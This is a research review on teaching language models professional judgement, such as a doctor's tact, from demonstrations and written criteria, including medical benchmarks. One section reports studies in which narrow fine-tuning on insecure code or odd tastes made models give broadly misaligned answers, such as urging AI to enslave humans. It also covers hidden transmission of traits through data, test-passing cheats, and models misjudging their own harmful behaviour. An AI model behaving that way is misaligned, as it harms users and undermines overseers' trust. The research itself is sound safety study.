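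The reported p-value for the literary questions is 0.041, so a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time if training had no effect. But the researchers tested the model at seven stages of training and chose this one partly because it had the lowest p-value. The other six ranged from 0.049 to 0.273. Multiplying 0.041 by seven, a standard correction for choosing among seven tests, gives 0.29. This correction is too strict here because successive stages of one training run resemble each other, but the uncorrected value is too low. The 0.041 also comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements, and a two-sided test would roughly double it.

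In another planned test, Zou and Xu checked whether the trained model gave higher probability to the real next passages of published stories. They said an increase would show that the model had become better at writing as well as at judging. The probability fell, and it fell slightly more for literary passages than for factual ones. They reply that fine-tuning can narrow a model's probabilities overall while improving its choice between two options. That may be true, but they didn't test any writing by the model, so the claim that it writes better has no support.

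The experiment can't show that the reasons helped either. Testing this would require a second model trained on Xu's decisions without the conversations, and perhaps a third trained on the explanations Xu wrote alone.

The pair's account of an earlier failure may be more useful. They first built a tree of criteria for fiction, with six main dimensions, each split into two or three narrower ones, some of which split again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any one branch, and when they had to choose one, their answers misrepresented their judgement. This is an anecdote, but a senior oncologist who had to mark a consultation on dozens of items might have the same difficulty.

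### From examples to an explicit standard

A developer who has only examples can try to work out the standard behind them. PARED, the method that Wiliński and colleagues developed, does for written responses roughly what policy capturing did for clinical psychologists. It describes each response by eight named features: how helpful and how harmless another model judges it to be, its length, and how much it concerns each of several topics. A classifier then learns to tell expert responses from the model's own using only these features. It estimates the probability that a response came from the expert as

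$$D=\sigma\left(w^{\top}P_2(z)+b\right)$$

where *z* is the list of features, *P*<sub>2</sub>(*z*) adds their squares and products, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The reward for a response is log *D*. A response that the classifier thinks 80% likely to be the expert's earns −0.22, and one it thinks 20% likely earns −1.61. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the model towards the expert's mix of features, and anyone can read the weights.

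The researchers tested this with 4,000 demonstrations of how to answer adults and children. Another model compared the results with the original model's answers.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

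PARED evidently learned something from the demonstrations that fine-tuning missed. Directly rewarding the two obvious virtues made the fine-tuned model worse, so the weights learned from the examples mattered. But on a second model, the direct reward outperformed PARED, 75.9% to 61.8%.

The readable weights also helped explain a failure. When the researchers kept the classifier fixed throughout training, average responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. They could see from the weights that the classifier had learned to treat longer answers as more expert-like, a fault that would be harder to trace in an ordinary reward model. Refitting the classifier as the model changed kept responses near 648 tokens.

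GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so PARED has yet to recover a human expert's standard. It also can't discover a feature that nobody listed.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Preferences* that people's choices don't show which principle guided them unless people also give reasons. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the longer response. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that more detail is better, but the annotator objected in a note to the shorter response's dismissive tone.

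Their method has a language model turn such notes into general principles, group similar ones, summarise each group, and keep the principles that best predict the annotators' choices. They compared the resulting constitution with one a model had inferred from the choices alone. Of 51 people who read both, 41 preferred the first for their own use.

That result doesn't isolate the benefit of reasons, because half of the ten principles in the preferred constitution came from a separate survey about the values AI should follow. Many participants said they liked its attention to ethics, safety and fairness, which were much more common in that survey than in the annotators' notes. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set and rated the principles inferred from choices alone as slightly fairer. The argument about underdetermined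 choices doesn't depend on the survey, because it is the same argument from Bayes' rule that applied to the two kinds of doctor. Bell and colleagues also accept that several constitutions can fit the same annotations even when reasons are available.

### Two older comparisons of showing and telling

Two experiments with GPT-4, a 2023 model, directly compared examples with written instructions. Both concern personal preferences, on which each participant is the only authority.

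In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to produce four emails each, mostly by editing GPT-4's drafts. The participants also wrote and refined a prompt describing what they wanted. They then chose between emails on new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, a small model trained on the four emails | 68.8% |
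| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same small model | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own instructions | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

DITTO starts with brief fine-tuning, then treats the participant's emails as better than anything the model writes, and usually treats the model's later attempts as better than its earlier ones. Four examples can therefore produce many comparisons for preference learning. The method's success shows that a developer can get a lot out of a few demonstrations, but not that demonstrations convey more than instructions, because nobody trained a model on the instructions with similar effort. The fairest comparison is between the two GPT-4 prompts. The prompt with examples won 66 of its 128 comparisons and the prompt with instructions won 60 of its 128, a difference that could easily be chance.

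In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others answered questions from GPT-4, an approach the researchers call GATE. GPT-4 then used the text to predict each person's answers to new questions about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept.

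GATE did better than the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also rewarded speed. For the articles, open questions also did significantly better than having people label examples. For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraph were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though that could be noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities until one appeared. The most reliable version of GATE for these addresses had GPT-4 invent awkward cases for the person to judge. Much of the advantage over unaided writing may therefore come from having the cases chosen for the person, as in de Haan and colleagues' method of questioning an expert only where two explanations disagree.

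### Asking the trained model for the rule

If a model could learn a norm from examples and then state it, a hospital could train one on good consultations and ask it to write the guideline. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found encouraging signs that models can do this. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it, and the models could then describe it when asked.

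Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. When a model was trained on risky choices, all of its answers about itself matched what it had learned. So did 85% of answers from a model trained to write insecure software, and 56 to 66% from models trained to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word. The researchers also found that adding a single fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity reproduced most of the effect. The set for risk had little effect on answers about software, and vice versa.

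That finding suggests that training may simply push the model towards risk in whatever it writes, including its answer to "risk or safety?", without giving it any knowledge of its own policy. A tendency that one word can describe is also much simpler than a norm about when to stop talking.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to professional judgement. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between flats, loans or holidays using randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for decisions the researchers had not taught the models to make. The researchers could check every report because they had chosen the attributes and knew the true weights, but nobody knows the true weights behind a prosecutor's decisions.

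Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models have almost no self-knowledge of behaviour they acquired in ordinary training. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its answers about AI agents in general (0.28) and with other models' answers about themselves (0.35). The largest models were no better at predicting what was distinctive about their own behaviour. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

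These results are compatible with the earlier ones because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour gives a model a strong tendency that shows up in its answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about many smaller differences between situations. A norm learned from consultations would probably be more like those smaller differences, since most of the skill is in treating similar patients differently.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training. A hospital that asked its model for a guideline would therefore need to test the answer. It could put the guideline in the prompt of an untrained copy and check whether both copies made the same choices for new patients. The cases where they differed would be good ones to show an oncologist,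 who could say which copy had behaved properly.

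## Experiments on copying the wrong parts of a demonstration

An expert's decisions can teach a model things that the expert's stated criteria leave out, but they also contain much that the expert never meant to teach. An oncologist's transcripts, for example, include her greeting, her favourite phrases and conversations from afternoons when she was running late. Psychologists use the term "over-imitation" for children copying actions that visibly do nothing towards a goal. Here it means a model copying features of a demonstration that are unrelated to the norm being illustrated.

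### A group that never explains its norm

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether a model could work out a group's norm by watching the group and by noticing when the group shut it out. Three models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both copies of GPT-5 Nano, know the norm and always follow it. The newcomer, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, doesn't know it. When the newcomer takes part, each question goes as follows:

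1. All three models write an answer with their reasoning.
2. If the newcomer's message satisfies the norm, the other two share their reasoning, which improves its chances of answering correctly.
3. If the message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response."
4. The newcomer writes a new message, and the exchange repeats for three rounds.

The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over the 50 questions. The refusals come with no explanation of what it did wrong. Wynn and colleagues chose unexplained refusals because people also tend to enforce norms through silence and exclusion.

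The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that no model could rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They adapted 38 of the norms from instructions such as including a star, writing exactly three paragraphs, or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involved invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

In the baseline condition, the newcomer had a record of its last ten debates and no other help. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%, well below the accuracy in a control where the others always shared their reasoning. A version using Claude Sonnet was also largely unable to follow the norms. However, nobody had told the baseline newcomer that there was a norm. It was only prompted to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others stopped engaging.

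Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a second model edits the newcomer's messages. They tried four designs.

| Module | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | The group's conversations | Edits the message to match their patterns |
| Infer and edit | The group's conversations | Describes the norm, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | The group's messages and the newcomer's rejected ones | Looks for a rule that separates them, then edits |
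| Theory of mind | The group's messages and the newcomer's | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then edits |

Direct edit worked best, with models following the norm 61% of the time on average. With infer and edit, Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, followed the norm 63% of the time, but GPT-5 Nano did so only 12% of the time and Qwen3, which has 8 billion weights, only 6%. Norms that required a single insertion were much easier to follow than those that required an exact count (61% compared with 17%). Some differences were unrelated to the rule's difficulty. With direct edit, Qwen3 began messages with the required invented word 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when it was "zorbax".

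### Copying the habits along with the norm

In the over-imitation test, individual members of the group also had habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, and the habits were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module identified the lightning bolt as required, but also treated the three habits as required in every message. In another run, the norm was to include a star, and the contrastive module missed it and treated "velmish" as required instead.

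Modules that followed the norm better also copied more habits. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules copied somewhat less than the others, but a more accurate description of the norm didn't reliably reduce copying. Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm, though this comparison is a little unfair because copying any one of the habits counted, and a model may use a word like "side" by chance.

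The researchers told the direct-edit module to match the patterns in the conversations, so its copying followed their instructions. The copying is more surprising in the contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which they prompted to find the simplest rule that separated the group's messages from the newcomer's. The prompts even included a hint that the norm might be a required symbol or another "silly" convention, and a developer could not give a comparable hint about bedside tact.

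Wynn and colleagues then made it a disadvantage to copy irrelevant habits. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. A selective learner would have left out the sonnet and still followed the norm, but accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4, both fell by more than half.

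The researchers conclude that the models kept copying, noting that the falls were especially large for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier test. But the falls don't measure copying directly, and a norm may also be harder to find in conversations full of sonnets.

### How children choose what to copy

*Over-imitation*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes the experiment that began this research. An adult took a treat out of a transparent puzzle box, adding some steps that visibly did nothing. Young chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, but three- and four-year-old children copied them.

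One explanation is that children take the useless steps to be a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) write that when a puppet then gets the treat without those steps, children often object, unprompted, that the puppet has made a mistake. A child who only wanted to please the adult would have little reason to correct a puppet.

Another explanation is that children assume a deliberate action must do something. In one study, experimenters discouraged five-year-olds from doing anything "silly" and left them alone. The children stopped copying the useless steps when those steps involved a separate container unconnected to the treat. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that children's understanding of the box and their social motives both matter.

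Children also copy less when they can see another reason for an action. When an adult turned on a lamp with her head because her hands were full, 14-month-olds tended not to copy her. In later studies this selectivity disappeared during the second year, but older children still ignore actions that look accidental. Similarly, a note that the clinic was running forty minutes late might help a model explain a doctor's hurry, if the model could use the note.

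Wynn and colleagues contrast their models with children, who copy less when copying has bad consequences. But in the experiment they cite, the useless action destroyed or lost something valuable to the experimenter. Hoehl and colleagues describe children who repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet because they kept performing useless steps. The 200-word limit is more like the race, since copying harmed only the newcomer's own performance. Children may therefore differ less from the models than this contrast suggests.

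Arbitrary norms are a good test of learning from observation alone, but the results may not carry over to a consultation. Models are trained on many accounts of doctors giving bad news, so a model may already treat a pause as important and a cough as irrelevant. Every norm in the experiment also fits in a sentence and can be checked by a program, and none requires judging how much a patient can take in. The newcomer was a small model whose weights weren't adjusted, so it is unclear what a larger one, or one fine-tuned on the same conversations, would copy.

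### What real demonstrations contain

Some of the unwanted content in a real demonstration, such as a favourite phrase, is particular to one expert. The effects of haste may appear only on certain days. Prejudice and outdated habits can be shared by a whole office or profession. If prosecutors in one town charge teenagers from a particular estate more readily than others, every file from that town may contain the same bias.

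Demonstrations written by another model may also pass on traits that no reader could detect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on number sequences from a badly behaved model could make the new model behave badly too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A developer who uses a model in place of an expert therefore can't rely on reading the demonstrations to find every fault.

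### Narrow training with broad effects

Demonstrations that contain a fault in one kind of task can also make a model behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an unexplained security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

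In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Training on this data did not produce similar misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code. Like a reason attached to a demonstration, the stated purpose changed what the model learned from the same code.

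Betley and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Most of this work used data written at least partly by models. One group also tried incorrect answers written by people. Those caused broad misalignment too, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherent answers, which makes the result harder to interpret.

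Even harmless oddities can spread in this way. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while one trained on popular tastes did not. An expert's eccentricities might therefore affect more than a model's style, although no one has shown this with a professional's real mannerisms.

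A model may learn a broader behaviour than the one demonstrated because the broader one is easier to learn. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only within the trained task if training penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. But general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more stable when researchers disturb the model.

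Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage (2026)* describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but much of that recovery depended on the lengths of the responses. After removing the difference in length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* calls the cause an open question and cites evidence that insecure code and bad advice lead to different kinds of misconduct.

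These training sets also consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas most of an oncologist's consultations would presumably be good. Baines and colleagues showed that changing 2% of the demonstrations could reverse a model's choice between two norms, but only those demonstrations distinguished the norms. No one knows how many rushed consultations it would take to make a model generally careless.

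### More demonstrators

Comparing several experts should help remove personal style. Suppose one doctor in five coughs before giving a prognosis. The chance that four doctors picked at random all do so is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. But if 95% of doctors avoid the word "dying", the chance that all four avoid it is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%. A model could therefore learn that coughing is optional, but would probably mistake the shared habit of avoiding "dying" for a norm.

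Hoehl and colleagues report that children copy more faithfully when several people perform an action the same way. In one study, five-year-olds dropped the useless steps after a second adult showed them the efficient method, but only if that adult engaged with them. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally until they knew of several solutions, and then preferred the kind ones.

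The evidence from models is less encouraging. Wynn and colleagues' theory-of-mind module compared two group members and was instructed to look for what all the messages shared, but it still copied individual habits. Variety can make things worse if all the examples share a fault. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)*, spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

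The developer also has to decide how the demonstrators should differ. To keep a model from learning a clinic's habit of rushing, they must include doctors from clinics that don't rush, so they must first suspect that rushing is the problem.

### Bad examples and refusals

Bad examples help only if their differences from the good ones reveal which feature matters. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a typical rejected message might lack the lightning bolt, the star and "velmish", while the group's messages contained all three, so a learner couldn't tell from the contrast which one mattered. A message with the lightning bolt but no star would be much more informative, as would two consultations that differ only in whether the doctor stops talking when the patient cries. To produce such a pair, an expert has to pick out the feature to change, even if she can't explain why it matters.

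A learner can also create its own contrasts by leaving out one feature at a time. A newcomer that starts with a message containing all four candidate features will get an answer, and then needs at most four more messages to find out which ones the group requires. The experiment allowed up to 150 rounds, but the modules had no instructions to plan such tests. More elaborate reasoning about the refusals barely helped. In a smaller comparison on six norms, adding another layer of reasoning about the others' beliefs raised norm-following from 20.0% to 21.1%.

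A hospital could test which omissions upset patients by having a model leave things out of conversations with simulated patients, since it couldn't do this in real consultations. An oncologist would judge each conversation. The model may need many conversations to find a fault if she says only "wrong", but just one if she says "you kept talking after he started to cry". That more specific comment is already close to a written rule.

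### Naming the fault during training

Another remedy, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting, is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and then remove the request. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

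Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish easier for the model to predict, so a stronger general tendency to speak Spanish would do little to improve its predictions during training. The instruction does not account for the capital letters, and the model learns to use them.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially lowered it in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in their training data. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it did not help.

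In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a biased set of decisions. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and the rest had low ones. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, worked much worse.

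A developer could do the same with the town's charging files by adding an instruction to treat teenagers from the estate more harshly, then removing it. But someone would first have to discover the bias. A formula fitted to past decisions might reveal it, but only if someone had recorded where each suspect lived.

Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on real Reddit replies that were persuasive but abusive. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response" during training made the finished model less abusive without making it less persuasive. Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work. In another experiment, which tested whether models agree with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

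Instructions that strongly produced the fault before training usually worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the experiments. This is a problem for faults that are hard to describe. *Inoculation Adapters (2026)* includes three cases in which written instructions only weakly produced the unwanted trait, so those instructions would probably offer little protection against it.

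However, an expert may sometimes be able to show the fault instead of describing it. Wichers and colleagues ran an experiment on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test, and one of their most effective prompts contained an example of cheating. An oncologist might point to a consultation that shows the fault.

The fault can also return. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still show broad misalignment when told "You write insecure code." Likewise, a model trained with a note that the clinic was running late might rush whenever a patient mentioned a delay.

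Experts can usually name a fault more easily than they can state the norm it breaks. An oncologist can say that a consultation was rushed without being able to say how long each pause should have lasted, and rushed consultations may be identifiable from the appointment log alone. Prejudice and outdated habits are harder to label because experts who share them may not see them as faults. Doctors who once withheld bad news to protect patients' hope would probably have labelled those consultations good.

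## Clinical tact in assessments, trials and deployed systems

Medical schools were grading bedside manner long before anyone tried to train a chatbot in it. Many use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates see a series of actors playing patients. An examiner can use a checklist to record what the candidate asked and did, or give an overall rating of how well the conversation went. The checklist works like a rubric, and the overall rating is an expert's verdict without reasons. In one well-known experiment, the two methods gave opposite results for experienced doctors.

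### Why experienced doctors did worse on checklists

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients, and an examiner scored every interview with a checklist and an overall rating. The physicians got better overall ratings than the students and residents, but worse checklist scores.

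Examiners using a checklist give credit for each question asked, so a student can outscore an experienced doctor. A student who has no idea what is wrong asks every question, while an experienced doctor forms a view early and skips questions whose answers wouldn't change it. On a 20-item checklist, a student who works through 18 items scores 90%, while a doctor who stops after ten because the patient has begun to cry scores 50%.

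The physicians were no better at diagnosis than the others, however, so the evidence that they interviewed better rests on the examiners' ratings. In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues tried to find out what the examiners had responded to. They coded every utterance in filmed interviews by groups of the same sizes. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the physicians said, but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification", though with 14 people in each group they could easily have missed moderate differences.

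Medical educators came to treat the 1999 result as true of checklists in general, but Wood and Pugh thought two psychiatry stations were too little evidence for that. They analysed 27 stations from examinations of internal-medicine residents. Checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with years of training in 13 stations, and the ratings rose while the checklist scores did not in only one. But their most senior candidates were in their fourth year of residency, so the study couldn't show whether checklists penalise doctors with decades of practice. A psychiatric interview is also probably more like breaking bad news than most internal-medicine stations are.

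Examiners have since improved their checklists. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes a shift from plain yes-or-no items to grouped items that can carry different weights.

The problem is more serious for a developer than for an examiner, because a rubric used as a reward changes the model instead of only measuring it. Reinforcement learning on a list of questions would push a model towards the student's style of interview. A developer could reduce this effect by writing separate criteria for each case and deducting points for needless questions.

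*CardioBench* (2026), a test of models on heart care, warns that warm, fluent language may earn a good overall rating even when an answer leaves out warning signs or information a patient needs in order to consent. A sensible compromise would be to use written criteria as minimum requirements and have experienced clinicians rank the responses that meet them.

### Knowing whom to trust

Clinical supervisors make a different kind of overall judgement every day when they decide whether to leave a trainee alone with a patient. Van Enk and ten Cate (2020), in *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, argue that supervisors know more about their trainees than they can or will write down. In one assessment they quote, a supervisor admits that a trainee's notes often don't make her plan clear, but is sure the trainee has it well in mind. Van Enk and ten Cate reject the assumption,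 which they take from two philosophers of education, that "if you cannot tell, then you do not know".

These judgements can also be wrong. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues note in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) that workplace ratings often vary more with the supervisor than with the trainee. They also cite an experiment in which OSCE examiners changed a score after hearing an anecdote about the candidate. They want to keep the part of a supervisor's intuition that concerns the trainee's readiness and remove the part that comes from prejudice or hearsay, but they accept that no clear line separates the two.

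When pressed, supervisors can often explain why they trusted someone, much as the neonatal nurses could explain their suspicions when interviewers asked about particular babies. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (2024), by ten Cate and colleagues, sorts the reasons into five groups: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Like the seven questions in the *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, the list has no weights. Agency means acting without waiting for instructions, and humility includes asking for help, so a supervisor still has to judge how much of each a trainee should show on a busy ward.

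Supervisors' forms may be more useful to developers than the list. One Canadian scale, designed for surgery, runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". An oncologist may find it easier to say how closely she would want to watch a model's next conversation than to score its tact out of ten. In the Netherlands, a committee can give a trainee lasting permission to work with less supervision. Supervisors in one paediatrics programme there submit separate assessments before they meet and agree on a decision. A hospital could assess a model the same way to reduce the influence of a single doctor's preferences.

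Weber and Taneja propose a similar system for AI. Their software first only observes a professional, then writes drafts that a person reviews, then does work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For each promotion, the software must need fewer corrections than before and a person must authorise the change. A drop in quality demotes it automatically. Because a low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional checks. Their small pilot used a language model as the judge and did not test whether the promotions were safe.

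### HealthBench and its successors

The largest attempts to put good clinical conduct into written criteria are tests for language models. OpenAI released the best known, HealthBench, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. As with other rubrics, a model judges which criteria a response meets, but a response also loses points for doing things that the criteria say it should avoid.

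Several tests now follow the same plan.

| Test | Conversations or cases | Criteria | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Health questions from the public and from clinicians |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | Clinicians' questions about their work |
| LiveMedBench | 2,756 | 16,702 | Clinical cases, chosen to avoid overlap with training data |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 | 5,262 | Mental-health conversations in eleven languages |
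| ClinConsensus | 2,500 | 75,000 | Chinese clinical practice |

*ClinConsensus* (2026) has more criteria than HealthBench, with exactly 30 for every case, and gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of them. In MentalHealthBench, 39% of the criteria are penalties. Penalties may be a good way to assess tact, because it is often easier to identify a tactless response than to state the norm it breaks.

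Models have improved quickly on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the HealthBench answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models outscored the physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) compared 22 current models in November and left out HealthBench because it no longer distinguished well enough between them. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 49.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 48.9. These scores are averages across five tests, most of them about diagnosis, records or administration.

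On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models all scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions. These scores don't show that the models would do well with a frightened patient, because the user in every conversation is a clinician. The communication tasks presumably involve work such as helping a doctor explain a treatment.

The physicians' scores on HealthBench Professional are harder to interpret. The Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The models may have given better answers, but the result also resembles the one from 1999, when experienced physicians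 scored badly on checklists. The physicians may have lost some points by leaving out things they thought a colleague didn't need to hear. OpenAI could test this by asking experienced clinicians to give the same answers overall ratings without telling them who wrote each one.

### Whether the criteria capture tact

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies HealthBench as an "atomic" rubric, in which each criterion measures whether a response does something, not how much. But much of tact concerns how much to say and when. HealthBench Professional also grades only the model's next response, so it can't show whether a model paces bad news well over twenty turns.

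Most of the criteria also repeat existing written guidance. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) sorted the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional using a language model and manual checks. It set aside 150 as non-clinical, such as those about formatting or asking for more information, and matched 881 of the other 985 to a passage in an authoritative guideline. The matches suggest that those criteria are medically accurate, but they leave at most 254 criteria (22%), counting the non-clinical ones, that could contain something the guidelines lack. The physicians seem mostly to have applied written rules to particular cases, which is useful but different from writing down tacit norms.

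Other criteria leave the difficult judgement to the grader. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which requires the grader to decide how much certainty is too much. Models may apply such standards differently from clinicians. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI judges tried to separate complete medical answers from those that clinicians considered incomplete. Their AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. When given examples or more detailed rubrics, they called more answers incomplete but were no better at telling the two apart. At least one of the judges, Llama 3.3, is far weaker than today's leading models, which may do better.

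Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about asking for more information. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the criterion and the physician together leave 81.8% of the variation in the grades unexplained. This figure overstates the disagreement between physicians, because the calculation has no separate term for response quality and so the 81.8% includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses.

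Their more useful finding is that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it suggests that some disputes about a response would disappear if the graders knew as much about the patient as the patient's own doctor does.

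In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for faults in the grading criteria of HealthBench Professional. A majority of the models judged 56% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. In 89% of conversations, a majority also found that the rubric left out something the request called for. These percentages are rough, because the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty and no clinician checked their judgments.

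Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether scores change when a developer makes the mistake of splitting a criterion that can be met in any of several ways into separate items. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points requires a response to do at least one of three things when a patient is upset: name the emotion, offer a pause, or ask what worries the patient most. A response that does one of them earns all 6 points, but it earns only 2 if the developer splits the criterion into three items worth 2 points each. On HealthBench Professional, splitting such criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that contained them, although the ranking of six models stayed the same in a wider comparison.

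Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting requirements to do "at least one" of several things into separate items, though they acknowledge that "at least one" may be exactly what the physician meant. For tact, splitting could do harm, because a model trained on the separate items would learn to name the emotion, offer a pause and ask about worries all in one message, which is a lot for someone who has just received a diagnosis.

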